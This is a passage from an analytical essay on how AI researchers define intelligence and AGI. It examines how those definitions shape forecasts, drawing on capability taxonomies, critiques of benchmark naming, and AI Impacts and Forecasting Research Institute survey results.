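The framework also leaves the problem of totals to be solved within each faculty, since each needs its own score. Memory includes knowledge of facts, memory of particular events, memory for skills, remembering to do things later, and forgetting what is out of date. A system that knew an encyclopaedia by heart but remembered nothing from yesterday could still get a middling score for memory if the tester simply averaged the tasks. Burnell and his colleagues suggest that more sophisticated statistics might work better, but someone would still have to decide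 how much each kind of memory should count.

So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind say good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, they announced a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. A forecaster who used the framework before the tests existed would have to say who would build them and by when.

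### Workarounds and real abilities

Both lists name abilities inside a mind, but testers see only what a system does. Burnell and colleagues accept this and avoid assuming a particular mechanism. They say that AI systems needn't have separate short-term and long-term memories like a human brain, and that a test should measure how well a system keeps track of information over time. Yet they also say that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning. Two systems could give the same answers to every logic problem, one by reasoning and the other by matching patterns, and a test of what they accomplish couldn't distinguish them.

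Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a language model may reread a long record of earlier conversations because it can't store new memories, or search the internet for a fact it can't recall reliably. They think people who mistake these workarounds for broad ability could misjudge when AGI will arrive.

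A person who keeps a diary because of a bad memory also has a workaround, and it may serve them well. The difference matters in practice if the workaround fails where the real ability would have succeeded. Hendrycks and his colleagues say that rereading long records takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A tester could check this by giving a system a month-long assignment. If the system still kept track of everything at the end, the objection that it lacked "real" memory would be about its method, which a definition based on what systems accomplish doesn't consider.

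Access to tools can also change what a test measures. The DeepMind group notes that a history test no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. Banning search makes the test a better measure of memory but a worse guide to what the system will do in an office. Forecasters making predictions about memory should specify whether they mean with or without search.

### Strange intelligence

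In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel question whether human categories suit AI. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weigh them. For any formula that scores a system's intelligence, an equally plausible one will give a very different score. A single score might still be informative if abilities always rose and fell together, but a program can beat every human at chess without being able to find its way to city hall.

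Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. An image classifier might label thousands of photographs correctly and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics take such errors as proof that the system doesn't understand the images. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments in which classifiers fooled by altered images were responding consistently to features that people can't see. They also point out that nobody takes optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

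They conclude that a single bizarre failure or impressive success shows little about a system's overall ability. IQ tests may indicate wider abilities in people because people who do well on them tend to do well at certain other things, but the same correlation may not hold for machines. In the 1960s, the AI researcher Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Chollet thinks that in such cases the developer solves the test and the program only records the solution.

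This argument is very strong against a single score but weaker against a profile of separate abilities. A profile can show how strange a system is, for example if it beats 99 per cent of people at reasoning but only 5 per cent at social cognition. However, it can show this only for the abilities that somebody chose to list.

Burnell and colleagues largely concede this. They call their taxonomy a starting point, accept that some parts of human cognition may not be relevant to AI, and are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit it neatly. Their example of an ability that AI systems already have and people don't is perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They expect later versions of the taxonomy to include such abilities, so a forecast that uses the taxonomy has to name the version, as does a forecast that uses METR's tasks.

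Chollet defends human categories more directly. He agrees that human intelligence is specialised, and compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and people who are good at one of these tend to be good at the others, but fitness would not help anyone on the surface of Venus. Chollet argues that any measure of intelligence needs a range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to humans are the only range researchers can currently assess meaningfully. He therefore considers a human frame of reference necessary, and rejects attempts like Legg and Hutter's to put all intelligence on one universal scale.

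Hendrycks and colleagues could add that they set out to define human-level AI. Whether a machine can match a well-educated adult is a question about human abilities, even if the machine is strange. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reply that this question is less important than it sounds, because an AI system could be extremely capable for years without having a human pattern of abilities. Susan Schneider, the philosopher whose work they build on, warns that people who expect human-like AI to come before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

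The strangeness objection therefore matters most for forecasts that use human-level AI as a warning sign. Hendrycks and his colleagues partly allow for this by defining several other kinds of AI, which could arrive before or after AGI. One is "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A system might be able to do that while scoring zero for musical judgment, in which case a government that waited for a score of 100 per cent before acting would act too late.

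## The view that the abilities meant must be stated first

Some critics want everyone who makes a claim about machine intelligence to state which abilities they mean before they measure anything. For example, a government that wants early warning of "pandemic AI" has to name that ability, because "human-level" may not cover it. According to O'Reilly's *The Problem with Intelligence*, a suitable definition has to start with what people want the system to do. GPT-3 could probably give a good answer to a question about soaring on air currents, but according to the article, that answer probably has nothing to do with an eagle's understanding of flight.

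### The argument in five steps

The case against leaving the definition aside, or reducing it to something easy to measure, runs as follows:

1. A forecast about AI names a target, such as human-level intelligence or the ability to practise medicine.
2. Whether a system has reached the target depends on which abilities the name covers.
3. If nobody states those abilities, a convenient measure takes their place, and nobody argues that it is the right one.
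4. The convenient measure leaves out some of the abilities that the name covers.
5. Readers therefore credit the system with abilities that nobody specified or tested.

This view is a reconstruction from several critics, who each defend part of it. Sarma and colleagues say forecasters must clarify what they are predicting before anyone assesses the forecast. Sritriratanarak and Garcia say that without a precise definition, people argue from different and inconsistent ideas of intelligence, which makes their attempts to classify AI useless. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, complain that developers favour definitions that suit their benchmarks or help sell products. They add that outsiders may then assume a system has achieved a goal when it hasn't.

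*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) comes closest to making the whole argument. It holds that the difficulty of defining "AI" undermines any assessment of the risks, because nobody knows which capabilities people could develop soon or how likely they are to lose control of the results. But it concludes only that people lack knowledge, while the five steps end with people believing something false.

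The false belief doesn't follow from the first four steps alone. For example, shoppers know that a kitchen scale doesn't measure freshness, so it doesn't mislead them. A measure misleads people only if they still understand the target's name in its usual broad sense after someone has replaced the target with something narrower. The critics' best evidence that this happens comes from the names researchers give to programs and tests.

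### Naming programs after the abilities hoped for

Programmers label the parts of a program to remember what each part is for, but the labels don't change what the program does. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, ridiculed his fellow AI researchers for choosing labels like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show, and may mislead a lot of people, including himself. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

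In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a summary of the paper, Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes himself. Another of these mistakes was to treat a list of faults in one version of a program as if it were the next version, already written. In both cases, a program gets credit for something its author only hopes it will do.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) applies the point to tests. She observes that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, as with the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". The Stanford Question Answering Dataset mostly tests whether a model can find the words in a short passage that answer a question. When models beat people on tests like these, one headline was that computers were getting better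 than humans at reading. But the people were typically paid online workers, the tests covered a very limited kind of reading, and models could score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. The evidence at the time did not support the headline, though models have improved enormously since 2021.

Mitchell considers the defence that such words are just shorthand, since the engineers know that their program doesn't read as a person does. She replies that the public and journalists may not know this, and that the shorthand can unconsciously affect how experts see their own systems. The headlines support her first claim well. For the second, she quotes the lead researcher on DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as saying that it "thought it would win". The quotation shows how he talked, but it is weaker evidence of what he believed.

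John McCarthy defended the use of ordinary words in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), his comments on a later paper by McDermott. He thought an everyday word could serve as a technical term without all its connotations, provided that nobody later relied on those connotations without changing the axioms. McCarthy was discussing logical systems, where anyone can check the axioms, but his condition also works for forecasts. A forecaster may use "reading" to mean a score on the Stanford questions, but may not then conclude that the system can review a contract. McCarthy's approach is more practical than McDermott's advice, because nobody would know what to expect from a forecast of "G0034 by 2035."

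### Value choices that look technical

Even when a measure of intelligence isn't misleadingly named, someone has to decide what it includes. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that this can't be a purely technical decision because intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, so people with different values can reasonably disagree about what counts as intelligent.

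They sort definitions of AGI along nine dimensions. Five of them show how much a definition can include or leave out:

| Question | One choice | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which work counts? | OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work | Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value for other reasons too |
| Do physical tasks count? | Morris and colleagues exclude them | Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should enter an average American home and make coffee |
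| Is intelligence a property of individuals? | Most benchmarks test one system working alone | Bostrom also considers the combined intellect of all humanity |
| Does it include judging goals? | Legg and Hutter count only success in achieving them | An intelligent system might also question whether its goals are worth pursuing |
| Must the definition be measurable? | Morris and colleagues require it | Bostrom's collective intellect would be very hard to measure |

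*Unsocial Intelligence* also gives an example of researchers adopting a convenient measure without arguing for it. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so their claim implied that these abilities mattered less than translating or writing code. They didn't explain why.

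Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard such choices as unavoidable and want people to make them openly, but they doubt that openness is enough. They cite research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports rest on choices that only specialists can follow. Publishing those choices doesn't help a lay reader who can't work out what the alternatives were. In AI, a list of included abilities may likewise be of little use to a reader who can't tell what is missing.

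According to the 2025 paper, convenient definitions prevail partly because a high score on a popular benchmark brings reputation and money whether or not it reflects performance in real use. Another reason is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight things that researchers have meant by "general", including a wide variety of tasks, success on unfamiliar data, and performance that people find surprising. A developer can describe each new model as more general than the last for years without choosing between these meanings.

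They want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal and to pursue many specific goals instead. They concede that a better definition might avoid some of the problems, but argue that people like the idea of AGI because it gives the field a single unifying vision, which conflicts with being specific. They also argue that "intelligence" and "generality" would keep their flattering associations however carefully anyone defined them. If they are right about the associations, stating the intended abilities is only a partial remedy, and forecasters would do better to drop the word.

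A short essay, *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration*, describes the same process as a loss of meaning. It argues that developers of game-playing systems have reduced "play" to making permitted moves in search of victory, although playing chess or poker with another person involves much more. A father who lets his daughter win is still playing, but a program that did the same would look faulty. The essay warns that "intelligence" may be shrinking in this way to whatever AI can do, so that apparent progress in machines comes partly from narrowing the word. It also notes that companies compare AI with people on admissions tests that some institutions are abandoning because the tests measure human capacity badly.

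But whether a measure's omissions matter depends on the claim being made. Leaving out fathers and daughters doesn't affect a forecast that a program will beat the world chess champion, but it does affect a forecast that machines will be good playmates. Definitions also differ in what they omit. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) finds that they often overlook creativity, social intelligence and planning for the future. DeepMind's framework includes social cognition and planning, so this criticism applies to it much less than to a test of software tasks.

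### One word with several meanings

A longer argument can change the meaning of "intelligence" from one step to the next. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* accuses Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* of this. The book discusses systems that exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and argues that one might take control of the world and use it for purposes people would hate.

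The critique finds three meanings of intelligence in the book: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do, a single quantity that can rise or fall, and skill at prediction and planning. It then rates how likely four of the book's predictions would be under each meaning:

| Prediction | Most human mental tasks | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
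| The system improves itself very rapidly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains every "superpower", such as hacking and social manipulation | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It pursues absurd goals, such as filling the universe with paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It never changes its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four predictions likely, so the critique concludes that Bostrom's argument works only if the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through. For example, a system with every human mental ability could manipulate people, but it could also reflect on ethics and, according to the critique, would be extremely unlikely to care only about paperclips.

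These ratings are admittedly vague and subjective, and a commenter on the post challenges several of them. The commenter argues that a system could improve several abilities at once, so rapid self-improvement doesn't require a single quantity. The commenter also points out that some people with a deep knowledge of literature and moral philosophy have had terrible desires, so broad ability may be compatible with goals that humans would find abhorrent. If both points are right, Bostrom could use the broad meaning throughout without contradicting himself. Separating the meanings shows which factual questions the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't refute his argument.

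### What "an AI that can do medicine" could mean

Suppose a forecaster says that by 2035 an AI will be able to do medicine. There are at least three ways to read this:

| Reading | What it requires | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Passing medical exams | Recalling medical knowledge and applying it to written cases, often by choosing from listed answers | Finding out the facts of a case, deciding whether anything is wrong, and acting on the answer |
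| Diagnosing from records | Picking out what matters from incomplete notes, scans and test results, ranking possible causes, and recognising when the record isn't enough | Questioning and examining the patient, agreeing on a treatment, and checking whether it worked |
| Caring for a patient over years | Remembering the patient, noticing slow changes, adjusting treatment, knowing when to call a specialist, and being someone to whom the patient will admit skipping the pills | Surgery, emergency care, public health and research |

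Someone who hears that an AI "can do medicine" may imagine the family doctor in the last row, even if the forecaster had only an exam in mind.

A system that does well on one reading may do badly on another. Suppose that every case in an exam describes a sick patient, and that a system spots a certain disease in 90 per cent of the cases where it is present. In a clinic, perhaps only 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, and the system finds 9 of them. If it also raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the 990 healthy patients, it flags 99 healthy people. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are correct, or about 8 per cent. The exam couldn't reveal this weakness because it included no healthy patients.

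*Extended Intelligence* (2022) points out that two theorists may describe the same task differently, so they can disagree even about a single row of the table. "Diagnosing pneumonia" might mean labelling an X-ray correctly or deciding whether a frail 84-year-old should go into hospital tonight.

People may fall back on convenient measures such as exams because they have no practical alternative, even if they know that medicine involves more. An exam takes a day or two and has an answer key. To show by 2035 that a system can look after a patient for ten years, a trial would have had to start in 2025. The forecaster must either accept a shorter trial or use some other sign of success, and both choices leave something out.

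A narrower reading is sometimes the right one. A hospital that wants a second opinion on its scans needs only a system that can diagnose from records, so the system's lack of bedside manner is irrelevant. Vague praise is the greater problem. Mitchell quotes an IBM executive's claim that Watson, the company's question-answering system, could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The claim describes none of the three abilities, but a hopeful listener could take it as evidence of any of them.

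### When the forecaster states the measure openly

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people will substitute a convenient measure for the abilities they meant, and that nobody will defend the choice. Suppose a forecaster writes that by 2035 an AI will score at least 90 per cent on a particular medical licensing exam, and adds that she is making no claim about patient care. Her measure is narrow and convenient, but she hasn't substituted it for anything, because the exam score is what she set out to forecast. She can leave "intelligence" and even "medicine" undefined without misleading a careful reader.

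Legg and Hutter say that they don't specify the capabilities an agent needs, and they argue at length for their formula. METR says which kinds of task it uses and when its measurements become unreliable. But Sohl-Dickstein based a forecast about a full day's "intellectual work" on METR's software tasks, which is the kind of substitution the critics describe. The critics' claim is therefore true of only some forecasts, and their conclusion that readers are misled should be limited to those.

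People who repeat a forecast sometimes leave out the limits that the forecaster stated. Some readers learned of METR's results through Faisal's headline that AI could finish "a week's worth of human work", although METR mostly tests software tasks. The headline may have misled them even though METR had stated what it measured. A forecaster can make this less likely by putting the restriction in the phrase that others will quote, such as "a week of software work".

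A stated definition can still be too broad. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* complains that an OECD report defined AI so broadly that any software would count. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) makes a similar objection to writers who claim that AI already has human-level intelligence. It argues that their definition would include even a simulation of intelligence, so they have assumed what they set out to prove. It compares this to defining gold so broadly that simulated gold would count.

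The comparison with gold is open to doubt, because a simulated gold bar is worthless but a simulated addition still gives the right total. The two sides disagree about, among other things, whether intelligence is more like gold or addition. Still, a definition that every plausible system would meet is useless for a forecast, even if everyone can understand it.

### How much to state in advance

Sciences often measure first and refine their definitions later. In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Astronomers didn't agree on a formal definition of "planet" until 2006, when they adopted one that excluded Pluto. Le Verrier didn't need a definition because he had told observers where to look. But anyone who bet in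 2000 on the number of planets in 2010 would have needed to know which definition applied, because the new definition alone reduced the count from nine to eight.

Some researchers treat definitions of AGI as provisional in the same way. Morris and colleagues currently define it by what systems accomplish, but would consider adding the processes inside them if researchers learn to measure those. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a possible reason for this restraint, which is that a definition shouldn't settle an open factual question. A definition that required human-like reasoning, for example, would rule out in advance the discovery that some other process achieves the same results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are less convinced that a provisional definition can be neutral. Morris and colleagues want one vocabulary for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the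 best vocabulary for one of these purposes may be poor for another.

The remaining reply is that requiring a definition could block any claim. Nobody can list everything a good doctor does, and developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. A sceptic could therefore answer every result by naming another ability the definition left out. If forecasters had to wait for a complete definition, they could say nothing about AI in medicine, not even that it might be dangerous.

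Most of the critics ask for much less than this. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues decline to define AGI in their 2025 paper. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) want people to name the specific system they are discussing and its purpose. They study military AI, where the term covers facial recognition, autonomous weapons, and software that combines satellite and radar data. A criticism of one often doesn't apply to the others. To argue this, they borrow a working definition of AI and draw up a loose list of systems, which they say is neither complete nor rigorous. American Scientist's article likewise sets out to classify machines while acknowledging that intelligence has no scientific definition.

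In the same way, the forecaster in the medical example could say that by 2035 a system will diagnose patients from their hospital records at least as accurately as the median specialist, and that her prediction doesn't cover examining or treating them. She would still have to name the hospitals and decide who judges the diagnoses, but she wouldn't need a theory of medicine or of intelligence. A sceptic who accepted these terms in advance couldn't object in 2035 that the system had never examined or treated a patient.

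## Does the definition change the forecast?

Specifying the intended abilities takes effort, which is useful for planning only if different definitions lead to different dates. Surveys can test this directly by giving similar groups of people different definitions and comparing their forecasts. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has done this with AI researchers since 2016.

### Every task and every occupation

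In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues for AI research. The survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), asked about two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. For both targets, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

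Each researcher gave three estimates, each pairing a probability with a number of years, such as a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, although only one of them thinks the odds are even. The real answers also varied widely, so the averages don't represent a consensus.

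The 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 774 who answered the FAOL question gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2116, which is 69 years later. The two groups were much closer on the earliest plausible dates, with a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. AI Impacts has found a large gap between the 50 per cent dates in all four of its surveys:

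| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10 per cent replied, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they are weak evidence of how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026.

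### Why the gap is hard to explain

If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every task in any occupation, so a consistent forecaster would expect FAOL at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier. The researchers as a group expected FAOL decades later. HLMI requires every task, so the gap isn't due to the fact that a system able to do 90 per cent of tasks may still be unable to do most whole jobs.

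Some participants answered about HLMI and others about FAOL, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post about the survey, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. AI Impacts assigned the topics at random, so the gap probably comes from the questions and not from a difference between the two groups.

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They say that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, where the way a question is presented changes the answer. But respondents may have seen tasks and occupations as less closely connected than this assumes. The questions also differed in two other ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to predict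 when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and predict when that would happen.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations. Respondents may have assumed that automating an occupation includes its physical work while automating tasks does not. Or they may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite instructions not to.

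The earlier questions about particular occupations are a plausible cause. Respondents to the FAOL question had just thought of the job that would take longest to automate, which may have led them to give later dates, while those who answered about "every task" may have pictured ordinary tasks. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people the FAOL question without the questions that lead up to it. The instruction about disruption probably explains less, because it could move the date by decades only if respondents thought a long interruption to science was quite likely.

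Whether the gap supports the critics who want definitions stated first depends on its cause. If respondents included physical work in one question but not the other, they were forecasting different events, and a more explicit definition would have helped. If the order of the questions caused the gap, a better definition might have made no difference. In both cases, a journalist could cite the 2023 survey and give either 2047 or 2116 as the year when researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything.

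### The same definition in two formats

The way a survey asks for probabilities can also change the forecast date, even if the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asked half its respondents how many years it would take until HLMI was 10, 50 or 90 per cent likely. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

The 2023 respondents put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away when they were given a probability and asked for the number of years, but 34 years away when they were given a number of years and asked for the probability. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight and published a combined figure of 2047, 24 years after the survey.

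This effect is separate from the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since everyone in the comparison read the same definition of HLMI. If one survey gives 2040 for one definition of AGI and another gives 2055 for a different definition, the format alone could account for the 15-year difference.

The method of summarising the answers can also change the forecast. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers put a 50 per cent chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) 100 years away, in 2116. Averaging the respondents' probability curves gives 2136.

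### One name for several targets

Surveys have defined HLMI differently. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a recently reposted report on a survey from 2012 and 2013, defines it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Such a machine could be unable to do surgery or plumbing, and it could cost more than the people it replaced. The AI Impacts definition requires a machine to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

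In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers about "human-level machine intelligence". They defined it as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. "Collectively" allows a separate machine for each task, as Nilsson's employment test does. The remaining tasks, less than a tenth of the total, could include all the hardest ones.

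Published forecasts don't consistently give earlier dates for easier targets. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put an even chance of HLMI at around 2040 to 2050. Zhang's respondents gave 2060 for over 90 per cent of tasks, the same year that AI Impacts found in 2022 for every task. These surveys took place in different years, with different samples and questions, so their dates can't show how much the definition affects the forecast. Plotting all three as one line labelled "HLMI" would mix changes in opinion with changes in the target.

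### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

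This definition specifies much more than "human-level" does, but a footnote in the same article describes the target differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best lawyer in a country is far better than one at the 90th percentile, so a system could meet the main text's definition years before the footnote's. The main text is more detailed and probably closer to what the panel read.

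The institute also asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year if that happened, rather than asking directly when such a system would exist. A poll of specialists with written criteria specifies who will judge, and it is easier to defend than the opinion poll Turing thought an absurd way to find out whether machines think.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and 2047. These years leave out the chance that the panel never agrees. If one person held the experts' median views, their overall probability of AGI by 2050 would be

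0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

For the overall probability to reach 50 per cent, the conditional probability must be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts put the conditional probability at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the overall median would fall in about 2057. Quoting "2050" without the condition makes the forecast about seven years too early.

The panel in the same survey also forecast METR's time horizon, which allows a better comparison between definitions. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 a model would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80 per cent success. The experts expected this about 20 years before AGI as the institute defines it. Anyone who treats a full day of software work as a sign that AGI is close disagrees with the panel about how the two are related, even if they accept both of its dates.

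On Metaculus, a website where people submit and update forecasts, the dates for two AGI questions are much closer together. A "weakly general" system must pass a Turing test and solve pronoun puzzles like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The other question requires a harder, two-hour Turing test, high scores on sets of academic and programming questions, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In late July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the other question.

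The stronger of these two definitions still requires much less than HLMI does, since assembling a model car is a small part of the physical work people do. The four-year gap between their forecast dates probably reflects expectations about robots as well as about general ability. Both dates also depend on someone running each test on a single system and announcing the result, and AI companies have little commercial reason to measure progress at Montezuma's Revenge. A system might therefore be able to meet the weaker definition well before anyone demonstrates it.

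A looser definition can move the forecast date up to the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. Under this definition, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. "A wide range" is far easier to satisfy than "every task". But the survey was small, and it took place almost two years after AI Impacts collected its latest answers, so progress in AI could explain part of the difference.

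### What the definition doesn't explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude in their RAND report that definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement about AGI dates. Language models drafted most of the report, which is a reason to check this conclusion against the surveys.

Forecasters disagree even when they are given the same definition. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked all its groups about the same eight-hour software tasks, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the others. Groups may read the same words differently, but a number of hours and a success rate leave little room for that. The disagreement over software tasks must come mostly from different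 beliefs about how fast models will improve.

Some apparent disagreements arise because people forecast different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: capability, deployment and social change. For a system that reads X-rays, capability means reading them as accurately as a radiologist does. Deployment means that hospitals use the system, which also depends on regulators, budgets and insurance. Social change might mean that fewer medical students choose radiology, or that patients in remote areas get a diagnosis sooner. One person could expect the capability in 2027 and another the social change in 2045 without disagreeing.

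In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts AI's capability and its adoption separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50 per cent chance by 2034. He calls the time from then until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs the "diffusion gap", and thinks there is an even chance that it will be shorter than ten years. He compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after it became useful for them, and notes that AI has so far spread faster. On these figures, his date for AI transforming office work could be about a decade later than his date for AI being capable of it.

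Confusion between these stages may also explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Both questions asked about capability, but if respondents thought of FAOL as the point when employers had replaced their staff, they were forecasting deployment.

### The forecasts for research mathematics

Forecasts can also be wrong when the target is fairly clear. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about 39 specific tasks, two of which concerned research mathematics. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year. Grace and colleagues report an even chance that by 2045 AI could prove theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals. They report the same chance that by 2050 it could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

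*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites in its notes "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", a collection of AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI said results without such proofs could contain errors.

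The announcement is OpenAI's claim about its own model, but outsiders can run the Lean proofs themselves. A successful check shows that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem named in the paper's title, and the editors of a top journal would have to find it new and important enough to publish. The 2023 question depends on the editors' judgement, which a proof checker can't make. If even a few of the theorems meet that standard, the forecast of an even chance by 2045 will have been much too cautious.

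The question about open problems is further from an answer. In September, OpenAI made a claim, based on the same model's work, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, requires a solution to be published and then waits at least two years to see whether mathematicians accept it, so even a correct proof from 2026 could not win before 2028. A forecaster who wrote "solve" and one who wrote "win the prize" could therefore need different dates for the same proof.

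The question behind the first forecast didn't mention intelligence. If that forecast proves to be about 20 years too late, the reason will be that the researchers expected slower progress, not that intelligence was vaguely defined. They also expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045, only two years before HLMI in 2047. If AI can already prove such theorems but still fails at many ordinary tasks, the two milestones are much further apart than the researchers thought.

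### Rewriting a vague forecast

"AI will match human intelligence by 2035" could refer to almost any of these targets. A forecaster with office work in mind might replace it with something like this:

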